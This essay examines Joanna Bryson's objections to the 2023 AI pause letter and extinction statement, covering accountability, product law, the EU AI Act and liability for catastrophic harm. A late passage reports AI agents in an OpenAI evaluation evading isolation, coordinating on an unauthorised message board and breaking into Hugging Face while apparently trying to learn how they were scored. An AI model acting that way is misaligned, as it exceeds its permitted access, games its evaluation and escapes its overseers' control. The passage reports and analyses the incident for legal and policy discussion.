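# Joanna Bryson's objections to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

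## The two appeals of 2023 and who Joanna Bryson is

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two nonprofits published appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known scientists in the field signed one or both. Joanna Bryson is Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a university of public policy in Berlin. She thinks AI can do serious damage, but she objected to the appeals' portrayal of it as a threat in its own right, because people build it, companies sell it, and the law can regulate both.

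### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but reached the news about a week later. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the embargoed text had appeared on social media too early and that somebody had maliciously added names to the list before the institute was ready to publish. The letter had over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May. In September, when the six months it had asked for ended without a pause, the institute put the total at more than 30,000 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

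Staff at the institute wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

The signatories' central demand was that every AI lab "immediately pause", for at least six months, any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data, so the pause applied to systems that did not yet exist, and companies could have kept selling the ones they had. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not bring it about quickly, whether because they refused or because nobody managed to organise it, governments were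 to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The letter includes no measure for judging in advance whether an unfinished system will be more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested in its FAQs that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number.

During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories wanted these protocols to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal courts.

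Alongside the pause there is a list of governance measures, and anyone judging Bryson's objections needs to know what is on it. The signatories wanted, at a minimum:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
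- liability, meaning a legal duty to pay, for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Fortune reported several of these measures as things governments should do. In the letter, however, it is AI developers who "must work with policymakers" to speed them up, so the companies must both stop and help design the rules that will bind them. Still, the signatories did not ignore the law or treat AI as a force of nature, since they asked for regulators, audits and liability. They also wrote that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

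Their reasons mix present concerns with speculative ones. They asked whether machines should flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all the jobs. The same series of questions also covered nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace humanity, and "loss of control of our civilization". The footnotes are similarly mixed. They cite both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far cleverer than people, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models.

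The prominent signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were on the institute's list of prominent names, but the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not. The list also included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. He and Bryson disagreed about the letter, although he had written a set of ethical principles for robots with her twelve years earlier.

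### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from AI, released its appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. The statement is one 22-word sentence, in which the signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

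The center said it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement could overcome that and "open up discussion". The statement was also meant to create common knowledge by showing experts who privately took the danger seriously how many others did. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing it on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions considered respectable in public.

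More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three companies then leading the field. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton's name heads the list. Senior people from Microsoft and Google also signed. Leaders from Meta did not, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This time, the center tried to prevent false names by confirming each signatory by email or personal contact.

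The first appeal makes demands of the AI labs, while the second makes none and has the labs' own chiefs among its signatories. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the second statement did not specify the risks, how severe they were, possible remedies, or who should be responsible for them. A chief executive could sign it without promising to do anything, which is a real weakness if one reads the statement as a policy. But the center offered it as the start of a conversation, and in the press release its director, Dan Hendrycks, did say who should act. He wanted the AI industry and governments to confront the risk to human existence while also grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".

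The danger in both appeals is usually called existential risk, although the word "existential" appears in neither the body of the letter nor the statement. The term covers human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future worldwide. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define it by moral weight and include risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter, emphasizes control. He writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the work people call AI safety is mainly about what happens once AI can rival humanity over who is in charge, and about preventing an AI with the wrong goals from taking over and possibly killing everyone. Both definitions could exclude a war in which AI weapons killed millions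 of people, or a chatbot that wrecked an election. This matters for reading Bryson, because someone who says that AI is "not an existential threat" may still think it is extremely dangerous.

### Joanna Bryson

Bryson came to AI from an interest in animal behaviour. She took a degree in behavioural science at the University of Chicago in 1986, worked for several years as a programmer for Chicago trading firms, and then took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. She earned a second Edinburgh degree, in psychology, in 2000 and a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001. In her curriculum vitae, Bryson (2025) also lists consulting work for LEGO on the robot kit that became Mindstorms. From 2002 she taught computer science at the University of Bath, where she founded the AI research group, and she moved to the Hertie School in February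 2020.

Her interest in ethics began during her doctorate, when she noticed that people became confused about what an AI system was once its makers had given it human features. The title of her first paper on the subject, "Just Another Artifact" (1998), expresses a view she still holds, that AI is a thing people make.

In 2010 the British research councils invited her to a retreat on robot ethics. She and thirteen others wrote the resulting "Principles of Robotics", which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council issued as a policy statement in April 2011. SCAI's *Joanna J. Bryson* (2023), a biography printed by a Singapore government conference, describes the principles as the world's first national-level "soft policy" on AI ethics, meaning guidance without the force of law.

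Bryson's best-known scientific work is "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases", which she published with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan in *Science* in 2017. The three researchers studied software that learns a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. The software represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. When the researchers measured how close these lists were, they found associations that psychologists had already found in people. For example, women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names were closer to words about careers. The software had picked up these biases from the human-written text it learned from, without anyone programming them in. The work is relevant to the 2023 debate because critics of the extinction warnings often point to present harms, and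 Bryson had helped demonstrate one of them six years earlier.

She has also spent much of her time on policy, advising the European Parliament, the European Commission, the OECD, the Red Cross and several national governments. In 2020 she joined a Brussels think tank's expert group on future AI rules. In March 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, she argued in *Wired* that Europe was in danger of using the wrong definition of AI. Germany nominated her to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that grew out of the G7, and she co-chaired its committee on AI governance from 2021. Google also appointed her to an unpaid outside advisory council on AI, but dissolved it in April 2019, about a week after announcing it, amid an outcry over its members.

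### Her three claims and where to find them

Bryson holds that the people and companies who make and use AI must answer for what it does, because nobody can punish a machine. She also holds that the rules and institutions that existed in 2023, or were on their way, are adequate to govern AI, especially in the European Union. Finally, she argues that talk of AI as a humanlike being or a danger to human existence distracts regulators from present harms, and that some of the people who talk this way intend it to.

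Bryson appears never to have set these claims out together in an essay against the two appeals, since her list of popular writing has no entries between June 2022 and the spring of 2024. Her objections therefore have to be gathered from blog posts, social media, podcasts and remarks to journalists. Marks (2023) interviewed both Bryson and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, for *Rage Against Intelligent Machines*, an article in the magazine of the main American computing society that described the last week of March 2023 as the start of a "fightback against AI". On 28 May, two days before the extinction statement, the Portuguese newspaper *Público* ran an interview under a headline that quoted her as saying, in translation, that we have found a way to scare people with artificial intelligence. A post of hers on Twitter from 31 May, which Häggström cites as an example of conspiracy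 theorising, opens with a remark about the timing of "the letter".

Some of this material is very short, and some of it was about something else. When Bryson said in early 2023 that rules "we have been recommending for about a decade are still enough", as the Hertie School reported, she was talking about the use of ChatGPT. The fullest statement in her own words is a podcast interview with Anja Kaspersen, the Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024). They recorded it on 26 September 2023, so it belongs with her 2023 views. It covers all three claims at some length, but neither woman mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement, so applying Bryson's remarks to the two appeals is an inference, though usually a safe one.

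Bryson's position on existential risk is harder to pin down than her reputation suggests. In June 2023 she told the news agency AFP that the abuse of AI was not an existential threat but, in her CV's summary, "just (potentially) a horrible, awful weapon". That October she spoke at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society, in favour of the motion that AI is an existential threat. Debaters do not always believe the side they argue, and she put an exclamation mark in brackets after the debate's entry in her CV.

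## Who answers for harm done by AI

Few of Bryson's remarks on the pause letter itself are on record, and she gives no verdict on it in the clearest of them, which appear in Marks's article of 11 April 2023 in Communications of the ACM. UNESCO had responded to the letter by urging governments to enact the ethical principles for AI that it had been developing since 2018. Bryson said there was no shortage of principles, but the AI sector tended to ignore them. She wanted "accountability for the people who wrote it", where "it" seems to mean the software, not the letter. She also wanted companies to prove that they had tested their systems and to undergo audits "just like in any other sector", and said "That's all they need to do."

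The signatories had also asked for audits, so the two sides seem to have been closer than one might expect. They differed over how unusual the situation was. The signatories thought the labs had to stop and write new safety protocols before continuing. Bryson thought the companies already knew what to do, and pointed to ordinary due diligence and DevOps, the routine software firms use to test, release and monitor their products.

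Most of Bryson's public work that spring was about responsibility in general. According to her CV at the Hertie School, the Wall Street Journal interviewed her, David Gunkel and Kate Darling on 10 April about whether robots should have moral or legal rights. On 17 May she lectured in Lisbon on "Authorship, Agency, and Moral Obligation". Her objection to the letter's language has to come from that larger argument, which she had been making for 25 years.

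### Why only people can answer for AI

Bryson's argument starts from her old claim that AI is an artefact. In her September 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, she compared it to nuclear power, which would not exist without human action, and contrasted both with the climate, which is simply "out there". Universität Bielefeld's *Wer von den Möglichkeiten profitiert, die KI bietet* (2023), a press release for a talk she gave that April, adds her view that ethics and responsibility make sense only between equals, and that an artefact is not the equal of the people who made it.

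She then argues that we hold people responsible through penalties, which work because people mind them. As she told the Carnegie Council, humans and other social animals hate to be isolated, and humans also hate to lose face or money. A sheep or a dog will do almost anything to stay with its group. Prison frightens people partly because it isolates them, and solitary confinement is a recognised form of torture. Programming a robot to produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone" does not make it dislike being alone.

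Bryson makes this argument most briefly in *Generative AI use and human agency*, a list of advice she posted on her blog in February 2025. She wrote that legal penalties do not change an AI system's behaviour, but that the law may hold accountable the companies that produce or deploy it, "or at least the humans in them".

Bryson's wording is a little too strong, since something like punishment can change a machine. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program scores what the system does, and low scores make similar behaviour less likely, which looks a lot like a penalty. But the developer decides what to score and when, and a court that wanted a system retrained would have to order the developer to do it, so her conclusion about whom the law should address still holds.

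Companies are a harder case, because they are also artefacts and courts regularly fine them. Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, examined this in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). The European Parliament had proposed that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", with a legal duty to make good the damage they caused. Bryson and her colleagues accepted that a legal system could create such persons, as it had created corporations, and asked whether it should. They looked at precedents in which such legal fictions had led to abuse or incoherence. They concluded that the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account when it violated someone's rights outweighed the "highly precarious" moral interests that its personhood might protect. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), Bryson guessed that the paper might eventually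 have more impact than her *Science* paper on bias.

The International Tin Council shows how legal personhood can be abused. In the 1980s a group of states ran the council, which bought tin to hold up its price. It ran out of money in 1985, and when its creditors sued the member states, the English courts held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. Making a robot an electronic person could protect its manufacturer in the same way, leaving a victim who won in court with a claim against a robot that had no money.

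An ordinary company can also be abused in this way, which is why courts sometimes hold its owners liable. But a company has people in it who can lose their salaries, reputations or freedom, while an AI system has none.

Bryson therefore objects to language that describes AI as the actor, because it draws attention away from the party that a court could punish. In her writing on AI ethics, she says the problem is people taking over the world, or corrupting large parts of it, "by pretending that robots are responsible". The passage appears on *Joanna Bryson*, Plutopia News Network's page for a podcast she recorded in June 2023, but it may well be older than the pause letter. She told the Carnegie Council that it made no sense to call AI itself responsible, though one could speak of "the responsible use of AI" or ask whether someone had crafted it responsibly. The title of a well-known 2018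 report that lists her among its 26 authors, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise refers to the use of AI.

The rule leaves open which people should answer. In the 2025 post Bryson told users that they were accountable for whatever they produced with AI, and that blaming the software for a text was as wrong as blaming a typewriter. AI companies could use that argument to avoid liability. She had partly addressed this problem in the Carnegie interview, where she said that technology expresses the user's intentions but also, increasingly, "what the corporation allows the users to do". It seems to follow that a company should take on more responsibility as its control grows. A student who hands in an essay full of invented references is solely responsible for them, but a company that sells an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, has made most of the relevant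 choices before the customer starts using it.

Like Bryson, the people who warn of extinction think that nobody can punish a machine, and they see this as a large part of the danger. Laws normally restrain people by threatening them, which would not work on a very capable system that threats could not influence. Bryson would threaten the owner instead, and this works as long as the owner can control the system. She and the signatories mainly disagree about whether owners will always have that control, and no argument about the meaning of accountability can settle that question.

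### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply

Other critics made a very similar case directly against the letter. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the letter had cited, published a response through the DAIR Institute, the research institute that Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that "so-called AI" is already doing harm, and that the harm comes from what companies and individuals choose to do with automated systems. It says regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

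As Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some themselves in 2021, including watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, with talk of "powerful digital minds" that had "human-competitive intelligence". They thought such language encouraged people to trust what a chatbot produced by suggesting that there was someone behind the words. In their view it also put responsibility in the wrong place, and they wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

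Bryson's view matches that last sentence, but she reaches it differently. The four critics' statement put "so-called" in front of AI and objected to inflated accounts of what it could do. Bryson is content to call the systems intelligent. She told the Carnegie Council that by intelligence she means responding to one's context, a definition more than a century old that came out of the study of animals, and that it implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. Her argument holds up better as models improve, because its only premise is that somebody makes them. If accountability depended on the systems being unimpressive, every new model would weaken the case, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.

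### The letter's own demand for liability

The signatories could reply to all these critics that they had also asked for accountability, including liability for harm caused by AI. Yoshua Bengio explained why he signed in a statement quoted by Communications of the ACM. He said the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He was worried about "what humans with bad intentions, or simply unaware of the consequences" might do with such tools and their descendants, a concern Bryson would be unlikely to dispute.

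The charge that the signatories blamed the machines is therefore mostly wrong, but a narrower version is more defensible. The Future of Life Institute's letter frames its questions about jobs and nonhuman minds as questions about what "we" should do, although most people had no say in either matter. A handful of companies were developing the technology, and the word "we" attributes their decision to all of humanity. This obscures who is responsible at least as much as talk of digital minds does.

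The signatories also described systems that no one, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. They meant this as a criticism of the labs, but it could help a company that is being sued. In many negligence cases the victim must show that the harm was foreseeable, and the company could argue that nobody can foresee what an unpredictable system will do. A judge might reply that selling an unpredictable product is itself careless. The signatories' demand for liability would have been stronger if they had said which standard they wanted. Under strict liability, which many legal systems apply to activities such as blasting, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

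On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend further deployment of OpenAI's GPT products. It alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged the dangers of GPT-4 and yet "disclaims liability for the consequences that may follow", leaving customers to use the product at their own risk. The complaint relied on existing consumer protection law and did not depend on the idea of a digital mind. It was much closer to Bryson's approach than the pause letter was.

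The charge of hiding the responsible party fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, because the statement names no company. But leaving out a name doesn't necessarily excuse anyone. The statement also mentions nuclear war without naming a government, and readers don't take that to excuse the people who would launch the missiles.

### Sorting extinction risks by who is to blame

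Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in June 2023 that one can take extinction seriously and still put accountability first. Both work at Berkeley, and Russell had signed both appeals. In *TASRA*, short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, they classified the ways in which AI might do harm on the largest scale, up to human extinction. They did not sort the risks by technology. They asked whose actions would lead to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant it. This gave them six types:

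- **Diffusion of responsibility:** many parties build and use the systems, and no one in particular is accountable for the result.
- **Bigger than expected:** the makers did not think their system would have much effect on society, as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
- **Worse than expected:** the makers wanted a large effect and expected it to be good.
- **Wilful indifference:** the makers know about the harm and accept it as a side effect of profit or influence.
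- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals or terrorists use AI to do damage on purpose.
- **State weaponisation:** governments do so, in war or against their own people.

In five of the taxonomy's six categories, Bryson's question about who should be held responsible has a fairly clear answer. One category, wilful indifference, is close to what she accuses technology companies of. The taxonomy therefore shows that people can discuss extinction without ignoring the companies' role.

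The exception is harm that many companies cause together. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story they call the "production web". Companies adopt AI tools to manage their business, and the ones that automate fastest win. Eventually automated firms trade mainly with one another, and no board can leave the race without ruining its company. Together the firms use up resources that people need to live, though each firm's owner may have obeyed the law. The rule that whoever owns and operates a robot is responsible for what it does identifies who is responsible for each robot, but not who is responsible for the combined outcome.

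Lawyers already face a small-scale version of this problem. According to a recent article on AIhub, courts find fault by identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting its breach to an injury. They developed this method for humans who make one decision after another, with traceable causes. An AI agent's behaviour depends on training data, design choices and live inputs that no single party fully controls, so the failure is "everyone's and no one's". Bryson would probably see this as a reason to keep better records. She had told Marks that companies must be able to prove what testing they did, and a legal duty of that kind shifts the work of tracing causes from the victim to the company. Such a duty would help a great deal with one faulty agent, but less with the production web, where every record might be in order.

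### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose the responsible company is easy to find. The prospect of paying damages is meant to make it careful in advance, but nobody can collect more than the company has. Economists call a defendant that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof", and a simple example with invented figures can show how this affects its incentives.

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss to the world of $10 billion. If the company that built it is worth $500 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only that $500 billion, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion. A safety measure that cost $2 billion and removed the danger completely would be worthwhile for society, but owners who considered only their own money would refuse to pay for it. If the harm were extinction, there would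 also be no court or plaintiff to hold the company liable.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic, he would have courts add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the larger harm that the company risked and could never have paid for. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement here. He would also require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

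In the invented example, the company ignores $9.5 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. If the same defect also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $95 billion for that accident would add the missing $9.5 billion (10% of $95 billion) to the company's expected costs, making the safety measure well worth its price.

The proposal works only if small accidents are common enough. With these figures, the chance of a minor accident must be at least 1.9%. At 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, more than the company is worth, and the original problem returns. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, using evidence from experts whose estimates differ by enormous factors. And some of the disasters that the signatories fear might give no warning, for instance if a system behaved well until it was strong enough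 to stop.

These limits are a problem for a policy that relies on lawsuits alone, which Bryson has never recommended. The testing and audits she called for in April 2023 would apply before anyone suffers harm, and she noted that the EU AI Act was going to make such measures compulsory anyway. Her remark about "the humans in" companies is also relevant, because a chief executive who might go to prison has something to lose regardless of the company's share price, although Bryson does not specify the penalties she has in mind. But rules that apply in advance need someone who knows what to test for, so the signatories' worry about systems their makers cannot predict is hard to dismiss.

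### California's suit against OpenAI

A real case has now brought many of these questions to court. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". That August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

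California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Bryson distrusts sentences like "the agents broke in", which newspapers can hardly avoid writing. That wording did not protect OpenAI, and California sued the company, as she would have advised. The diffusion of responsibility that worries Critch and Russell is absent here because one company ran all of the agents. In their classification, the break-in looks like harm that was worse than the makers expected, or like wilful indifference if the state can show that OpenAI knew its safeguards were too weak.

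The difficult word in the complaint is "foreseeable". OpenAI could say that no one had predicted that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would find a way to cooperate. California could answer that a company testing its agents' ability to hack should expect them to hack something. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, developers will have a stronger defence the less they understand their own systems, and legislators who share Bryson's aims will have a good reason to consider strict liability. If it accepts California's, it will have applied existing law to a developer whose system acted in a way the developer did not intend. Even a clear victory for California would not solve the problem of the $10 trillion accident, because in this case Hugging Face survived and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage.

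## Whether existing law and institutions could do the job

Bryson wants to hold the makers of AI to account through product law, which regulators and courts can already apply to manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices. In spring 2023 she wrote about the EU's plans with Meeri Haataja, who runs a Finnish company that sells software for AI governance. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, they argued that "all software should be subject to product law" and that the EU AI Act would largely achieve this (Haataja and Bryson, 2023).

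### How product law works in the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. Most duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products that already need safety checks and AI used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and policing. The Act places no new duties on most other software.

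Suppose a company wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants. Before it can do so in the EU, it must:

- work out how the program could harm people, for instance by marking down women, and reduce those risks for as long as the program is on sale
- check that the training data suit the purpose
- write technical documentation that shows an inspector how it built and tested the program
- make the program keep logs, so that someone can later reconstruct a disputed decision
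- design it so that a person can supervise and overrule it

The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements, and signs a declaration that it does. In most of the eight areas the company does the check itself, but products such as medical devices often need an outside body to do it. After the sale, the company must watch for problems and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, order changes or take the product off the market.

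Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7%. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems.

Bryson thinks this kind of law can keep up with a fast-moving technology because legislators don't have to describe the right way to build anything. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (journal issue dated 2023, submitted version dated January 2024), she explains that the industry itself establishes what counts as good and bad practice. When one company publishes a better way of testing, its competitors have to improve too, because a court may ask why they didn't.

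### Bryson on the draft and the finished law

In spring 2023 none of the AI Act was in force. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states, had settled its position in December 2022. The Parliament did not adopt its version until 14 June 2023 (Arnold & Porter, *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act*, 2023). Haataja and Bryson wrote their article just before that vote, hoping to influence the negotiations after it. An important part of the governance that was supposed to make a pause unnecessary was therefore still a proposal, which Bryson and others were trying to improve.

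Haataja and Bryson liked the Parliament's plan to let people complain to a regulator and demand an explanation of decisions made with AI. But they thought some amendments were too demanding, such as one requiring employers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using hiring software. They argued that hiring changes people's lives whether or not a computer is involved, and that a duty that applied only to AI would encourage companies to pretend their software wasn't AI.

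They were most worried about a proposal that would have let a provider sell a system without meeting the high-risk duties if it sent the authorities a one-page letter declaring that the system posed no "significant risk". The authorities would have had three months to object. The final Act still lets providers decide that some systems in the sensitive areas are not high-risk, for instance because they only do a narrow preparatory task, but providers must document and register that decision.

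Haataja and Bryson welcomed duties to document and test general-purpose AI models, but held that the severity of the models' risks was "specific to their applications". A language model that ranks job applicants is risky because hiring matters. The pause letter's signatories feared that a capable enough model would be dangerous whatever purpose its maker sold it for. The legislators eventually accepted part of that view. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

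Bryson has never been keen on that addition. In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), a chapter based on a 2024 conference talk, she complains that concerns about generative AI and human-level AI were forced into the Act during the commotion of 2023, although she accepts extra duties for the largest developers. She approves of the Act as a whole, calling it a "rock-solid piece of legislation" and praising it for being boring, since it mostly confirms that software makers have the same responsibilities as everyone else.

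She also thinks older EU laws do more to regulate AI than the AI Act does. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, she called the Act "almost an afterthought" beside two of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people correct data about themselves and challenge decisions made solely by machines. The Digital Services Act, which began to take effect in 2023, makes large online platforms assess the risks of their own services, including targeted advertising and recommendations, so that regulators only have to check those assessments.

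An Italian case from the same spring supports her. On 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter made the news, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until it had added privacy information and age checks. A regulator had used a five-year-old law, the GDPR, to halt a leading AI service, which the pause letter did not achieve. But the order concerned privacy and child protection, and the GDPR gives a regulator little basis for asking whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid.

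Laws also need people to enforce them, and Bryson described the EU's capacity to do so as "an ongoing empirical experiment". In April 2023 she and six colleagues published a study of complex EU merger cases from 2005 to 2020, which found evidence that companies were swamping competition officials with economists' reports. Officials with limited time might then approve a merger they should have stopped. An AI regulator that has to examine thousands of pages of safety documentation could face the same problem.

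### Would a pause have given the law time?

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), argued directly against the letter on grounds very similar to Bryson's. In the TUM interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (3 April 2023), he said that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide or put the proposed regulations into effect within six months. He preferred to use existing instruments, including more than 400 tools for applying the OECD's AI principles and a 70-page American guide to managing bias. He also wanted independent audits and outright bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons. He suggested that the signatories press the US Congress to legislate.

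Gasser nevertheless agreed with them that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful AI systems so that they would always be reliable and harmless. This is a problem for Bryson's account of product law, because an industry can only establish good practice if someone in it has a method that works.

Supporters of the pause argued that the law needed time to catch up. In the World Economic Forum video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell said that technology was moving very fast and that governments tend to move slowly. Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher who signed the letter, wanted to use the pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and decide what rules they needed. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that a pause longer than six months would be better but unrealistic. He expected the EU to finish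 its AI Act that year.

Hoos was nearly right, since the negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023 and the Act entered into force the following August. But its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, more than 28 months after the letter, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Russell was right about the speed of governments, so a six-month pause would have ended long before the law was ready. A pause might still have pushed legislators to act sooner, as the letter's organisers hoped.

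Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the letter at an online event held by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung on 27 April 2023. The transcript, *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, shows how much he and Bryson had in common. He advised regulators to copy what had worked in biotechnology, aviation and nuclear power rather than invent new approaches. His institute had lobbied for the AI Act to cover models like GPT-4. When asked about applying the GDPR to language models, he said it was a great idea.

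Bryson and Tegmark differ mainly over which existing law to copy. In the EU, a toy manufacturer can often certify its own product, while a vaccine manufacturer must convince a public authority before selling any doses. Haataja and Bryson approved of the Commission's effort to keep the burden proportionate, partly by relying on companies to assess themselves. Tegmark wanted a rule like the one for vaccines, under which companies would have to prove to outside experts that a powerful system was safe, and wait if they couldn't.

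If Gasser was right that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, the vaccine rule would itself have amounted to an indefinite pause. Bryson could call that an ordinary application of product law, and Tegmark could call it what he had been asking for. The distinction between regulation and a pause is therefore less clear than either side made it sound in 2023, because it depends on how much proof the regulator demands before a sale.

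### An atomic agency for AI

Bryson was far less satisfied with the world's institutions than with Europe's. In *Going Nuclear?*, an article published in the journal *Horizons* in the summer of 2023, she and David Backovsky, a security researcher at the Hertie School, described the global governance of AI as "deeply dysfunctional".

Their main example was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, where Bryson was one of the experts. The first Trump administration had insisted on a clause that kept the partnership from developing AI norms or policy. Its steering committee read the clause so broadly that the experts could not study the governance of AI, which outsiders had assumed was their main job. The experts had to invent their own projects and had little contact with the governments they were supposed to advise. Meanwhile, the OECD, UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency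 competed for the leading role.

Backovsky and Bryson proposed a central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. They admired how it combined technical skill with political independence. Its director showed that independence in 2003 when he contradicted the United States over Iraq's weapons. Backovsky and Bryson also wanted the new agency soon, since the atomic agency had spent 13 years building up its expertise before the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970.

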